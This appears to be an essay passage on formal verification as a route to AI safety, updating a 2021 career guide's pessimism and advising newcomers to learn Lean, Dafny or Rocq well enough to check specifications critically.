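A 2021 career guide was pessimistic about using verification to prevent an AI catastrophe. Its author estimated a chance of between a quarter and a third that an expert in verification tools would find a useful path to that goal. Proofs about real software took too much work, developers seemed unlikely to adopt the tools, and nobody knew how to write a specification for a safe AI system. The author also warned that a proof could create false confidence if the specification left out something dangerous.

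The first of these reasons has mostly disappeared, and the second is weaker now that companies pay for verification. Miranda describes formal methods as practical in a way they weren't five years earlier, and recommends Lean, saying it has no comparable alternative. Her claim about Lean is too strong, since Claude's proofs about the 123 libraries were in Rocq. The other two reasons still apply. Nobody has a specification for a safe general-purpose AI system, and false confidence is a bigger risk when proofs are easy to produce.

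In 2021, a newcomer had to spend years learning to write proofs before being much use to a verification project. Today it makes more sense to learn enough Lean, Dafny or Rocq to read a theorem and its definitions critically. It also makes sense to prove a few things by hand, which is a good way to learn how a missing assumption changes a theorem. A newcomer could then practise on published specifications by looking for a program that satisfies them but still behaves badly. Researchers at a recent Dagstuhl seminar, *Specification Engineering*, listed how to debug, validate and repair specifications among the field's basic open questions, so there isn't yet a standard course.
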